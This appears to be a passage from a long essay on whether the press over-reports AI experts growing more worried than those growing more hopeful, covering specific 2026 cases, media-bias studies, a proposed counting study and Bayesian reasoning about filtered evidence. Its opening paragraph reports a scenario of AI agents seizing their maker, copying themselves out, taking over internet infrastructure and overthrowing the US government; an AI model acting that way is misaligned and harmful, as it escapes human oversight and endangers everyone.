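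Christiano went into more detail on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November. According to Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he described a group of AI agents gaining control of the company that made them, copying themselves outside it, taking over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrowing the US government. He thought this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months but stressed that the timing was very uncertain. To record a change in his p(doom), an observer would still need a figure from him for the same outcome as in 2023.

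The AI Futures Project's update that month was about timing. All of its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who has warned about AI for years, was also shortening his timelines. These experts had mostly said that they expected very capable AI sooner, but a reader who came across all of their statements in one month might easily conclude that they had become more pessimistic.

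*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published in *Time*, added to this impression. In it, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wrote that there was "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. This alarming estimate, like Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10%, came without an earlier one to compare it with.

Other well-known figures in 2026 were not AI experts. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama publicly became more worried about AI. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman made the change because he saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could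 kill everyone. The announcement surprised many people, but their surprise doesn't show that his estimate of the danger had risen.

Neither Fukuyama nor Tsimerman counts as an AI expert, and nobody has a list of equally famous outsiders who became less worried. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

Ten names have now come up as signs of growing alarm: Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Hinton, Bengio, Christiano, the AI Futures Project, Häggström, Irving, Fukuyama and Tsimerman. Only Hinton, Bengio and perhaps Christiano are AI experts who publicly moved toward concern about the danger itself. The others announced a new timeline, gave a current estimate, criticised an employer, or work in another field. Selective coverage therefore only partly explains why there seem to be so many converts. Readers also hear about many worried people and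 assume they converted.

### Hopeful changes that made the news

Large outlets do not simply ignore good news about AI risk. The Guardian ran a headline about Daniel Kokotajlo's longer timeline in the same month that it published Dalrymple's warning, and the AI Futures Project listed several other reports of the change. Summaries can oversimplify these forecasts, however. Astral Codex Ten described the group's revision as a delay of three to five years for most milestones, but Kokotajlo's own median for artificial general intelligence had moved by less than three years.

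This shows that a delay can be news. However, Kokotajlo was already famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people had found frightening, and the revision let journalists return to it. The Guardian's headline still included "possible destruction of humanity". Because the revision was about timing, it is a good comparison for the group's shorter timelines in April and November 2026 but a poor one for Dalrymple's lower estimate of extinction risk.

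Bengio's case is stronger. The business magazine Fortune reported in January 2026 that he had become more optimistic, largely because of his own research on a safer kind of AI. This is a clear move toward hope by one of the most famous people in the field. Anyone who claims that the press reports only bad news has to explain why it covered Bengio's optimism but apparently not Dalrymple's.

Fame is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit every case. Readers recognise Bengio, so an interview with him is worth publishing whether he is hopeful or worried, while Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple are known mainly to specialists. But Coxon was hardly famous before September 2026, and neither was Sharma before February. Perhaps only hopeful researchers need to be famous already to make the news. With so few cases this is only a guess, but it is more precise than "the media prefer doom", and someone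 could test it.

Reporters also covered the news that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed away from some of his earlier views about AI's effects on the economy. The coverage shows that journalists are willing to report when a powerful person in AI retreats from a dramatic prediction. But a change of view about the economy doesn't belong in a count of changed opinions about catastrophe.

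The press also carries the views of people who have never been very worried about AI risk, such as the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Two weeks after Coxon resigned, VentureBeat published an article by Franzen, who wrote that he was less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. Gary Marcus responded to the extinction scenario within days.

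None of these sceptics changed his mind, so they can't be used to measure coverage of moves toward hope. But they do rule out the explanation that the count is lopsided because editors refuse to publish reassuring opinions. It seems more likely that newspapers publish worried experts, calm experts and stories about experts who became worried, but very few stories about experts who became calm, which would give readers the impression that experts only change their minds toward worry.

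### What researchers have measured in AI news

Most studies of AI news before ChatGPT found that it was fairly positive. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined thirty years of New York Times articles, up to 2016. Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage throughout, by roughly two or three to one. Worries about losing control of AI became more common in the later years but remained a small part of the coverage.

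Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) reached a similar result in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They studied around 400 articles that ran in five major American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics. The articles mentioned benefits more often than risks, but they tended to be more specific about the risks.

British coverage was also friendly to the industry. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed 760 articles from six mainstream British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, so academics who wanted to discuss the dangers of AI had to compete with product news for space. A third of the sources quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

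*How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after it, using more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles. Media attention to AI rose tenfold. Journalists relied more on experts and political leaders, and they associated AI more closely with danger. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds during this period, so the increase may partly reflect real changes among experts and partly a greater demand for warnings.

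These results don't directly show whether coverage favours moves toward concern, because the studies measured the tone of AI news, most of which has nothing to do with experts changing their minds. A newspaper could publish 100 articles about AI in a year, 80 of them cheerful stories about new products and discoveries, and still favour moves toward concern. If five experts became more worried that year and five became more hopeful, it might report four of the worried ones and one of the hopeful ones.

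The newspaper publicizes 80% of moves toward concern and 20% of moves toward hope, a publicity ratio of 4, even though its tone is overwhelmingly positive about AI. A newspaper with a gloomy tone might report every mind-change it hears about, so tone alone doesn't show which mind-changes a newspaper favors.

The older studies are still a useful check on exaggerated claims. They show that journalists haven't always been hostile to AI, though people who complain about "doomer" coverage sometimes talk as if they had. The research also suggests that the answer may depend on the year, so a publicity ratio estimated from 2018 would be a poor guide to September 2026.

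### How strong the case is

Dalrymple is the best evidence for an asymmetry, because the comparison is with himself. The contrast between Coxon and Garriga-Alonso is much more dramatic but is weaker evidence, since the two men differ in employer and date, and Coxon may not have changed his mind. Bengio and Kokotajlo are the best evidence against an asymmetry. The publicity ratio is more likely than not to be above 1, especially for experts who aren't famous, but any particular number deserves very little confidence.

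How people find these examples is also a problem. Someone who suspects that hopeful mind-changes go unreported will look for hopeful researchers whom the press ignored and find some, but they would also find ignored worried researchers if they looked for them. Leike described his nervousness in a 2025 memo that he kept inside Anthropic, and the OpenAI researcher who wrote *Personal Statement on AI Risk* described growing more concerned in an essay far less famous than Coxon's post. Hand-picked cases can show that both kinds of omission happen, but not which is more common.

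### A study that could settle it

A researcher would start by listing mind-changes without using news coverage, because a list drawn from newspapers would leave out the cases journalists missed. The researcher would decide in advance who counts as an AI expert, which years to cover, and what an expert must have said for the change to count.

Two people would then separately read each expert's own words, without seeing any coverage, and record whether the expert had moved toward concern or toward hope, and on what subject. Hinton's 2023 statement would need labels for both timing and danger, the AI Futures Project's updates would be labelled as timing only, and Coxon would stay off the list unless somebody found an earlier statement from him. If the two readers often disagreed, that would be worth reporting, because journalists face the same ambiguity.

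Researchers should record the direction of a change separately from its size. Transformer gives Dalrymple's starting point as 40–50%, while the introduction to his podcast interview gives it as 70-something percent in 2022. The size of his move depends on which figure they use, but he moved toward hope on either one.

Next, the researcher would match each move toward concern with a move toward hope by someone of similar eminence, measured, for example, by how often large news outlets mentioned the person in the year before the change. The matched experts should also have similar employers and have spoken at around the same time, ideally within a few months of each other, since Sharma and Coxon show how much the reaction to similar warnings can vary within a single year. It would also help to record how each expert announced the change, because a newspaper interview is almost certain to produce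 an article, unlike most posts on X.

Some experts have moved in both directions, so coverage of their moves can be compared. Bengio moved toward concern in 2023 and toward hope by 2026. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in January 2026 and shortened them in April and November, so it offers an unusually clean test of whether good and bad news about timing get equal coverage. These comparisons remove differences in fame between people, but a person's fame can still grow between moves, and Bengio was better known to the public in 2026 than when he first raised the alarm.

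The researcher would then count articles about each mind-change in a fixed set of large outlets over a fixed period, such as 30 days. Reprints should be counted separately from original reporting. Dalrymple's warning appeared in several countries, but if most of those outlets copied the Guardian, only one newsroom had decided it was worth covering. A passing mention should count less than a full article, and later articles that recall old warnings need their own category. Lichtenberg's piece about Coxon also mentions Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Leike and Sharma, so a single new warning can add to the coverage of four older departures.

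The average number of articles would be misleading because a few stories get nearly all the attention. The three resignation posts that Lichtenberg compares averaged about 36 million views, but almost all of those views went to Coxon's post, and the median was only 6.1 million. A better main measure is the share of mind-changes in each direction that got at least one full article in a large outlet. Dividing the share for concern by the share for hope gives the publicity ratio for those outlets.

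The list of mind-changes would have to be fairly long. Suppose large outlets report 60% of moves toward concern and 30% of moves toward hope, a publicity ratio of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 42 mind-changes in each direction. With only ten in each direction, a result of eight reported against three would not be conclusive, because a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 7% of the time if journalists treated both directions alike.

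Finding 42 experts who publicly became more hopeful may be the hardest part. A researcher could loosen the definition of an expert, but this would add people whom journalists have little reason to cover in either direction. The researcher could also find more cases by including changes of mind about timing and analysing them separately from changes about danger.

Even a perfect version of this study would miss experts who changed their minds and told nobody, because it would measure only how the press treats publicly stated mind-changes. The true gap would be larger than the study finds if hopeful researchers are also less likely to speak up, and smaller if worried employees keep quiet to protect their jobs.

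## Why would one direction reach the public more often than the other?

Moves toward concern might get more coverage because journalists prefer bad news. Readers do respond more strongly to bad news, but the effect is probably too small to explain a large gap by itself. Other causes arise among the experts before journalists get involved, and some of these favor moves away from concern, either by keeping worry private or by making hope more newsworthy.

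### Bad news

The best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a website famous in the early 2010s for headlines designed to attract clicks. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each to a random group of visitors, and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) started with records of 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015. Removing unsuitable ones, such as those that tested only one headline, left 12,448 experiments with about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks.

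The researchers used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful". Visitors were randomly shown different headlines for the same story, so differences in clicks came from the presentation. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by a relative 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by a relative 1% or so. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or roughly 32 extra clicks per 100,000 people who saw the headline.

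The effect is small but reliable. It held up with two other dictionaries, and it appeared even though Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared pairs of headlines from the same archive and also found that negative words helped, while positive words made no significant difference. Their model, which used emotional words along with features such as length and pronouns, picked the better headline 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

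An editor deciding whether to cover an expert's change of mind is choosing between stories, which these experiments didn't test. If editors gave out space strictly in proportion to clicks, a story with one negative word in its headline would get about 3% more space than a story with one positive word, a publicity ratio of 1.03. An editor with room for only one story might choose the slightly more clickable one every time, which would turn a small preference into a large gap, but only when the stories were otherwise almost equally attractive. Click rates in the experiments ranged from zero to nearly 15%, so most choices between stories wouldn't depend on one negative word.

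Warnings about AI are mostly frightening, but Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with fear slightly lowered the click rate, contrary to their prediction, while words associated with sadness raised it. They suggest that fear may matter more when people publicly share a story than when they privately click on one. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports the effect in its title for negative articles in general, not for frightening ones specifically. Jacob Coxon's resignation became famous through a post on X, so the effect on sharing is probably more relevant to his case than the effect on clicks.

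In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) studied physical reactions to news in 17 countries on six continents. About 1,100 people watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while finger sensors measured their pulse and skin conductance (University of Michigan, *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*). On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative stories. The difference wasn't statistically significant in every country, and it varied so much between individuals that the researchers concluded there was also a large audience for positive news. The experiment gives editors a reason to favour bad news, but it doesn't show that they do.

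Reporting on jobs gives more direct evidence about editors. Heinz and Swinnen (2015), in *Media slant in economic news*, found ten times as many German articles about companies cutting jobs as about companies adding them, and more than twenty times as many per job. The articles came from the newspaper Die Welt between December 2000 and September 2008, according to an earlier version, *Media Bias in Economic News*, and unemployment fell over that period. The study is close to the comparison needed for AI experts because it measured coverage of good and bad changes relative to the number of jobs involved.

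Part of the gap may come from how the changes happen. A company often cuts jobs in one announcement and hires people a few at a time. *Do economic news outlets prefer bad news?*, published by Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, describes an analysis of nearly 40 years of economic coverage in major American newspapers. Unemployment rises quickly in a downturn and falls slowly in a recovery, and newspapers often write about what they expect to happen next. Once the researchers accounted for both, the newspapers' apparent preference for bad news disappeared.

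If AI experts tend to become worried suddenly and hopeful gradually, moves toward concern would get more coverage even from editors who didn't care about the direction. Yoshua Bengio became alarmed soon after ChatGPT appeared, while David Dalrymple and Adrià Garriga-Alonso became hopeful gradually. Three cases can't establish a pattern, so a study of the coverage should record how quickly each expert changed.

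In medical news, journalists seem to do more of the selecting than the people who send them stories. The University of Bristol described a study in which good and bad findings were equally likely to get a press release, but the bad ones were more likely to appear in newspapers. If AI news works the same way, researchers who became more hopeful would get less coverage than those who became more worried, even if both groups publicized their changes of mind equally.

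Stories can also become more negative as people retell them. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'* (2025), an article about storytelling in science communication, describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. They remembered more from stories with negative events, and ambiguous events became negative with retelling. Dalrymple's warning in the Guardian was also ambiguous, and a reader of a third or fourth retelling would be unlikely to learn that he was fairly hopeful.

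### Surprise

Journalists also look for the unexpected, which can favour either direction. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google, few newspaper readers had heard a leading AI researcher warn about the technology he had helped to create. If most experts become worried, an expert who stops worrying will be the more unusual story. Editors who cared only about surprise would then report a larger share of the moves toward hope than of the moves toward worry, and the publicity ratio would fall below 1.

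This reversal may already have happened in the specialist press. Transformer, for example, led an article with Garriga-Alonso's departure. Bengio's optimism probably interested Fortune because its readers knew him for his warnings. But there is little sign of a reversal in the general press, where Coxon's resignation became an enormous story after more than three years of similar warnings.

The difference may come from what each audience expects. Worried experts still surprised the public, as the reaction to Evan Hubinger's figure showed, while hopeful ones surprised specialists. The newsworthiness filter could therefore favour concern in newspapers and hope in specialist publications. Moves toward hope would get more newspaper coverage only once ordinary readers assumed that AI experts were worried.

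Surprise also depends on knowing what the person used to think. Dalrymple's change is striking to anyone who knows about Safeguarded AI, the programme he ran, but a newspaper would have to explain both the programme and his earlier estimate before other readers could see why the new one mattered. Hinton's story needed much less explanation, since "AI pioneer fears his own invention" makes sense to someone who has never heard of him.

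### Famous names and dated events

Fame helps an expert's change of mind get coverage whichever direction it goes, as it did for Bengio. However, experts likely to move in one direction tend to be more famous than those likely to move in the other.

Most famous AI researchers became famous by building the technology, and people who spend decades building something usually think it is worthwhile, so a dramatic change of mind among them will almost certainly be toward concern. Safety researchers more often start out worried, so a dramatic change among them is likely to be toward hope, but few newspaper readers have heard of them. Journalists who chose whom to cover by fame alone would therefore still report more moves toward concern. The known cases fit this explanation, since Hinton and Bengio were builders while Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso worked on safety, but there are too few of them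 to show how much of the gap it accounts for.

Readers may also find AI developers more believable when they become worried, because a warning from someone who profits from AI goes against that person's interests. An AI company employee who becomes hopeful sounds like an advertisement. Garriga-Alonso also spoke against his own interests when he said that the work he was paid to do was no longer needed, but readers only notice this if they know what his job was.

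News stories are also easier to write when something happened on a particular day, such as a resignation. Someone who slowly becomes more hopeful may have nothing to announce. An AI company employee who starts to think the product could kill everyone has a reason to leave, while one who stops thinking so has a reason to stay. Resignations will therefore mostly come with warnings, regardless of which stories editors prefer. Garriga-Alonso was unusual because he worked in safety, so becoming hopeful removed his reason for doing the job.

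The order in which an expert's views become public can also matter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, researchers who study medical reporting have found that journalists favour the first findings on a question over later ones. If journalists treat experts the same way, the view that first makes an expert known will get more attention than any later correction. This could hide a move in either direction, but safety researchers tend to reach newspapers by warning about something, so their moves toward hope are usually the later, less interesting story. Daniel Kokotajlo is an exception, because his longer timelines made headlines.

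### Leaving the field

Someone who stops worrying about AI has less reason to keep writing about its dangers and may go to work on something else. This could make shifts toward worry much more public than shifts away from it, even if journalists treated both fairly.

Suppose that an expert who becomes worried stays in the field for ten years and speaks in public twice a year, while one who becomes hopeful writes a single farewell post and leaves. If each appearance has a 5% chance of reaching a particular reader, that reader has about a 64% chance of hearing from the worried expert and a 5% chance of hearing from the hopeful one, a publicity ratio of almost 13. The real ratio would be lower, since a reader who misses one interview is likely to miss the next for the same reason, and some hopeful experts keep talking.

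Several of the best-known hopeful researchers have stayed publicly visible, including Jan Leike, who still works on alignment, and Dalrymple, who discussed his views at length after he became more optimistic. These examples can't tell us how many others became hopeful and left quietly, because those people wouldn't be well known. To find out, somebody would have to track down former safety researchers and ask why they left. Some will have left because they lost hope, ran out of money or got a better offer, so not every quiet departure is a hidden move toward hope.

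### The cost of telling colleagues

Experts who remain in the field may find it awkward to say they have become more hopeful. In *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, the LessWrong forum user "deep" describes talking to a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure and, if not, whether he should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

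The question is partly fair, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe is worth a lot of effort, as "deep" acknowledges. But anyone who asks it is treating the researcher's belief as irrelevant to how he should spend his time, even though his top priority may have become a hundred times less important. "Deep" thinks the social circle around AI risk makes it harder for people to change their minds. A commenter replied that alignment by default was a minority opinion and that nobody knew how hard the problem was, so the researcher may just have met people who disagreed with him. The story is also second-hand and concerns one anonymous person, who was still willing to say what he thought.

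Social pressure is a plausible cause, partly because the field is small and close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose colleagues are often also their friends, housemates or partners. Much of the field's funding comes from a few donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on preparing for advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small may be disagreeing with their friends, their employer and their funders. This would make shifts toward concern more likely to become public than shifts away from it, though Transformer gives no example of a researcher who hid a shift away from concern for these reasons.

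Prominent optimists also have reasons not to change their minds. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, wrote that people find it harder to abandon a view the longer and more publicly they have held it, partly because they get better at defending it. This was a personal impression, and it applies equally to a professor who has spent years calling AI risk a fantasy. He suggested giving extra weight to junior academics, who may respond more readily to new evidence, though he accepted that they also tend to know less. If he is right, journalists are least likely to call the people who change their minds most easily.

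### Employers and confidentiality

AI companies have reasons to stop their staff from voicing concern. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind became stricter about what employees could publish from around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and he said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

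This is the clearest evidence of a filter that favours optimistic views, but it comes from anonymous former staff of one company and mostly concerns research papers. A paper on model misbehaviour isn't a statement of its author's p(doom). Still, an employee who needs permission to publish a worrying experiment would probably hesitate to publish a worrying personal estimate of the risk.

Companies also have interests beyond reassuring everyone. Transformer points out that AI executives often warn about catastrophe themselves, then argue that careful companies like theirs must build the technology before reckless ones do. An employee who says AI is extremely dangerous may therefore be repeating the company's message, but one who says the company is making the danger worse is much less welcome.

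Leike's memo is a small example of concern that stayed inside a company, while he published his hopeful essay under his own name. He may have had ordinary reasons for keeping the memo internal.

Confidentiality can also draw more attention to the warnings that do reach the public. If employees can't easily express worry while they work at a company, some will wait until they leave, as Hinton did, which turns a private change of mind into a dramatic public event. If ten employees become worried and one resigns, the public learns of only one change of mind in ten, but the resignation may get more coverage than ten cautious blog posts would have. The press could therefore be full of worried ex-employees while a company's current staff are, on the whole, more worried than outsiders realise.

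### Campaigners and the press

Advocacy groups that want tighter controls on AI have an interest in publicizing experts who become worried. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that well-funded campaigners strongly influence what the public hears. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticised a documentary in which the director, Daniel Roher, asks prominent people whether AI will be a disaster.

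Her main complaint is false balance, presenting two views as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. She objects to the film putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also says the film opens with the most frightening predictions and that Roher rarely challenges the people making them.

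She also looks at funding. Tristan Harris, whose call to action ends the film, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave the center $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The film's producers say that Harris approached them after ChatGPT came out and that his presentation persuaded them to make a film about AI. This is fairly good evidence that campaigners can influence which stories get told. The grant doesn't show that anyone paid for the film or that its worried guests were insincere.

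Weiss-Blatt's best example of a mind-change is minor. Jeffrey Ladish, who appears in the film as a worried expert, had once called for urgent government action to stop Meta from releasing its Llama 2 model openly. He later revised his position, which she commends, but the film doesn't mention his earlier one. Viewers therefore didn't learn that he had become less alarmed about at least one thing. His revision was about policy on open models, so it doesn't count as a move toward hope about catastrophe, but the same kind of omission could hide one.

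There are several good replies to her criticism. The film also features the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, enthusiasts such as Peter Diamandis, and critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, known for their work on AI ethics. One reviewer whom Weiss-Blatt quotes complained that both the doomers and the accelerationists got too much unchallenged time, and compared the first half to an overlong advertisement for the technology. This suggests the filmmakers liked extreme predictions of either kind.

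The charge of false balance also assumes that the evidence has settled the argument. That is reasonable when the question is whether the Earth is flat, but Hinton and Bengio, who are as distinguished as anyone in the field, take the danger seriously. Describing Yudkowsky by his fan fiction leaves out that he founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and influenced many researchers who now work on alignment.

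Some of her evidence suggests the opposite. She says the filmmakers made their guests look more moderate than they are by leaving out that Yudkowsky had called for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres, and that Connor Leahy wanted a 20-year halt to AI development. If so, the film understated their worry. Campaigners also compete for space with companies, whose announcements dominated the British coverage in 2018. Campaigners probably increase coverage of worried experts, but it is unclear by how much, and one documentary is poor evidence about the press as a whole.

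### Sempere and Bensinger

Selection can affect which arguments get made as well as which people get heard. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) explained why he thought people who gave a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within their lifetimes were probably wrong. His own estimate was about 10%.

Sempere pointed out that a small group of intelligent people had spent years developing arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, while no group had put comparable effort into arguments against. People who find the case silly usually move on. Newcomers then find detailed arguments on one side and hasty dismissals on the other, and even fair-minded ones will tend to be persuaded by the detailed arguments. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian theology, which has many more full-time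 defenders than full-time opponents. The forecaster also noted that defenders of evolution had built up thorough answers to their critics, so having better-prepared arguments doesn't make a group wrong.

Sempere was also suspicious because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He thought that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them easier to persuade of almost anything, true or false.

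Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied that this selection exists but matters little. People had been arguing about AI risk for a long time, and many arguments on both sides were already available for readers to look up and judge. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry, he wrote, this would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He thought there was some social pressure to worry about AI in the Bay Area but more pressure against it elsewhere, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction and takes time to consider seriously.

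Sempere answered that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its views, while nobody worked for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" that would argue the reverse. Bensinger replied that MIRI had originally aimed to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and that Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger within its first few years. Its first large donor, Peter Thiel, later stopped giving money because he found it too gloomy. Bensinger therefore thought MIRI's incentives had favoured optimism. He added that one would also expect to see many arguments for danger if those arguments were good.

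He thought that the most important selection effect favoured low estimates. Machine-learning researchers are the experts most people would trust, they greatly outnumber safety researchers, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe. In 2023, he wrote, even a 10% estimate could make someone in that field sound crazy, while a moderate estimate was respectable among effective altruists, a movement that funds much of AI safety. He made an exception for journalists, guessing that they had more to gain from bad news than from good news.

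Both men were relying on impressions, not counts, and they were describing different groups, so both could be right. A safety researcher in Berkeley may find it awkward to become hopeful, and a machine-learning professor in 2023 may have found it just as awkward to become worried. People who become hopeful were worried before, so they tend to have worried colleagues, who are the least likely to welcome the change. The same is true in reverse for people who become worried. Social pressure could therefore hide many changes in both directions. Whether it hides more of one kind depends on how strong it is in each group. The pressure has probably weakened among machine-learning researchers since Hinton and Bengio spoke out.

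Bensinger's strongest point, that readers can think of missing arguments themselves, doesn't apply to mind-changes, because nobody can work out by thinking that a particular researcher has quietly stopped worrying. His point about the thousandth argument doesn't apply either. Later arguments add less because they mostly overlap with earlier ones, but each expert's change of mind is a separate event. At a publicity ratio of 4, a reader who has heard of a hundred changes has as distorted a picture of the balance between the two directions as one who has heard of ten, and will probably feel more confident about it.

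## What is a reported mind-change worth once you know it was selected?

A news story about an expert becoming more worried about AI is good evidence of which way experts are moving if the journalist would have reported a move toward hope just as readily. It is much weaker evidence if the journalist was looking for a worried expert and would have ignored a hopeful one.

### What a one-sided source can show

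Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains this with a biased coin. The coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

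A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and another lands heads one-third of the time, a single flip that lands heads has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the first coin. To update, an observer multiplies the starting odds by the ratio, so even odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

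Suppose the speaker decided before flipping to report the fourth, sixth and ninth flips, whatever they showed. Each of the three heads doubles the odds, bringing them to 8 to 1, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker instead always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the probability drops to 6%.

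Finally, suppose the speaker wants the coin to look heads-favouring and, whenever at least three of the ten flips land heads, names three of those heads at random. A heads-favouring coin produces three or more heads 99.7% of the time, and a tails-favouring coin does so 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.4, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 59%. Similarly, if a newspaper covered only the experts who became worried, its stories would be weak evidence about the field even though each one was true.

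Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. One of three rooms contains $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room, then offers a switch to door 3. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but whether to switch depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, door 3 is the better choice. If the host always opens door 2, even if the money is there, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is a mistake.

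The Monty Hall problem specifies the host's rule for opening doors, but editors don't publish their rules for choosing stories. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that we really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply to what they tell us. For AI news, the evidence suggests that the filter favours moves toward concern, but we don't know by how much.

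### Why the size of the pool matters

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, and a reader wants to know whether it has had a calm or an alarming year. Each expert has a 0.5% chance of becoming more worried in a calm year and a 1% chance in an alarming one. The reader thinks the two kinds of year are equally likely, then hears that an expert has become more worried.

If the reader had picked one expert at random in January and followed only that person, news that the expert had become more worried would be useful evidence. It would be twice as probable in an alarming year as in a calm one, so the reader's confidence that the year was alarming should rise from 50% to 67%. But a reader who hears about "an expert" has learned only that at least one person became more worried. Among 1,000 people, the chance of that is 99.3% in a calm year and almost exactly 100% in an alarming one. The likelihood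 ratio is 1.007, so the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 50.2%.

| Experts in the pool | Chance that at least one grows worried, calm year | Chance that at least one grows worried, alarming year | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the year was alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 1.96 | 66% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 1.61 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 1.007 | 50.2% |

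The number of worried experts would be much more informative than the fact that there is at least one. A calm year produces five on average and an alarming year produces ten. If the press reported every case, hearing of only one by December would be about 77 times more probable in a calm year than in an alarming one, so a headline that seemed alarming would be strong evidence of a calm year. But this only works if the reader knows that the press missed nobody.

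The calculation assumes that experts change their minds independently, which they don't. They read the same papers, talk to one another and react to the same new models. If the 1,000 experts formed 100 groups of ten whose members always changed their minds together, the relevant row would be the one for a pool of 100, and news of a worried expert would be stronger evidence. But ten worried experts from one group would be no stronger evidence than one.

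Fame also makes the pool smaller. Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun. A reader who had decided in 2022 to watch those three would have seen two of them move toward concern the following year. At the rates in the example, two changes among three people are about four times more probable in an alarming year, but extremely unlikely in either kind of year. This suggests that the rates were higher for these men, or that something affected Hinton and Bengio at once, as ChatGPT may have done.

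Few readers chose those three in advance, though. Someone who picks the group after hearing the news could just as easily have picked the heads of the largest AI companies or the ten most cited researchers, and will tend to pick whichever group shows the most striking change. This makes the pool look smaller than it was.

Even a well-measured rate of mind-changes is only indirect evidence about the danger of AI. Experts might become worried more often because AI looks more dangerous, or because worry has become more respectable among their colleagues. To learn how dangerous AI is, an observer also has to judge how closely experts' opinions follow the evidence.

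### What silence is worth

A reader who has heard of no hopeful mind-changes may conclude that there haven't been any. This kind of inference is common and often correct. If nobody has mentioned that the prime minister resigned this morning, the prime minister probably didn't. Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) is named after the inference. It works because of what Goldberg calls the "coverage reliability" of a person's community, a phrase quoted in Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012).

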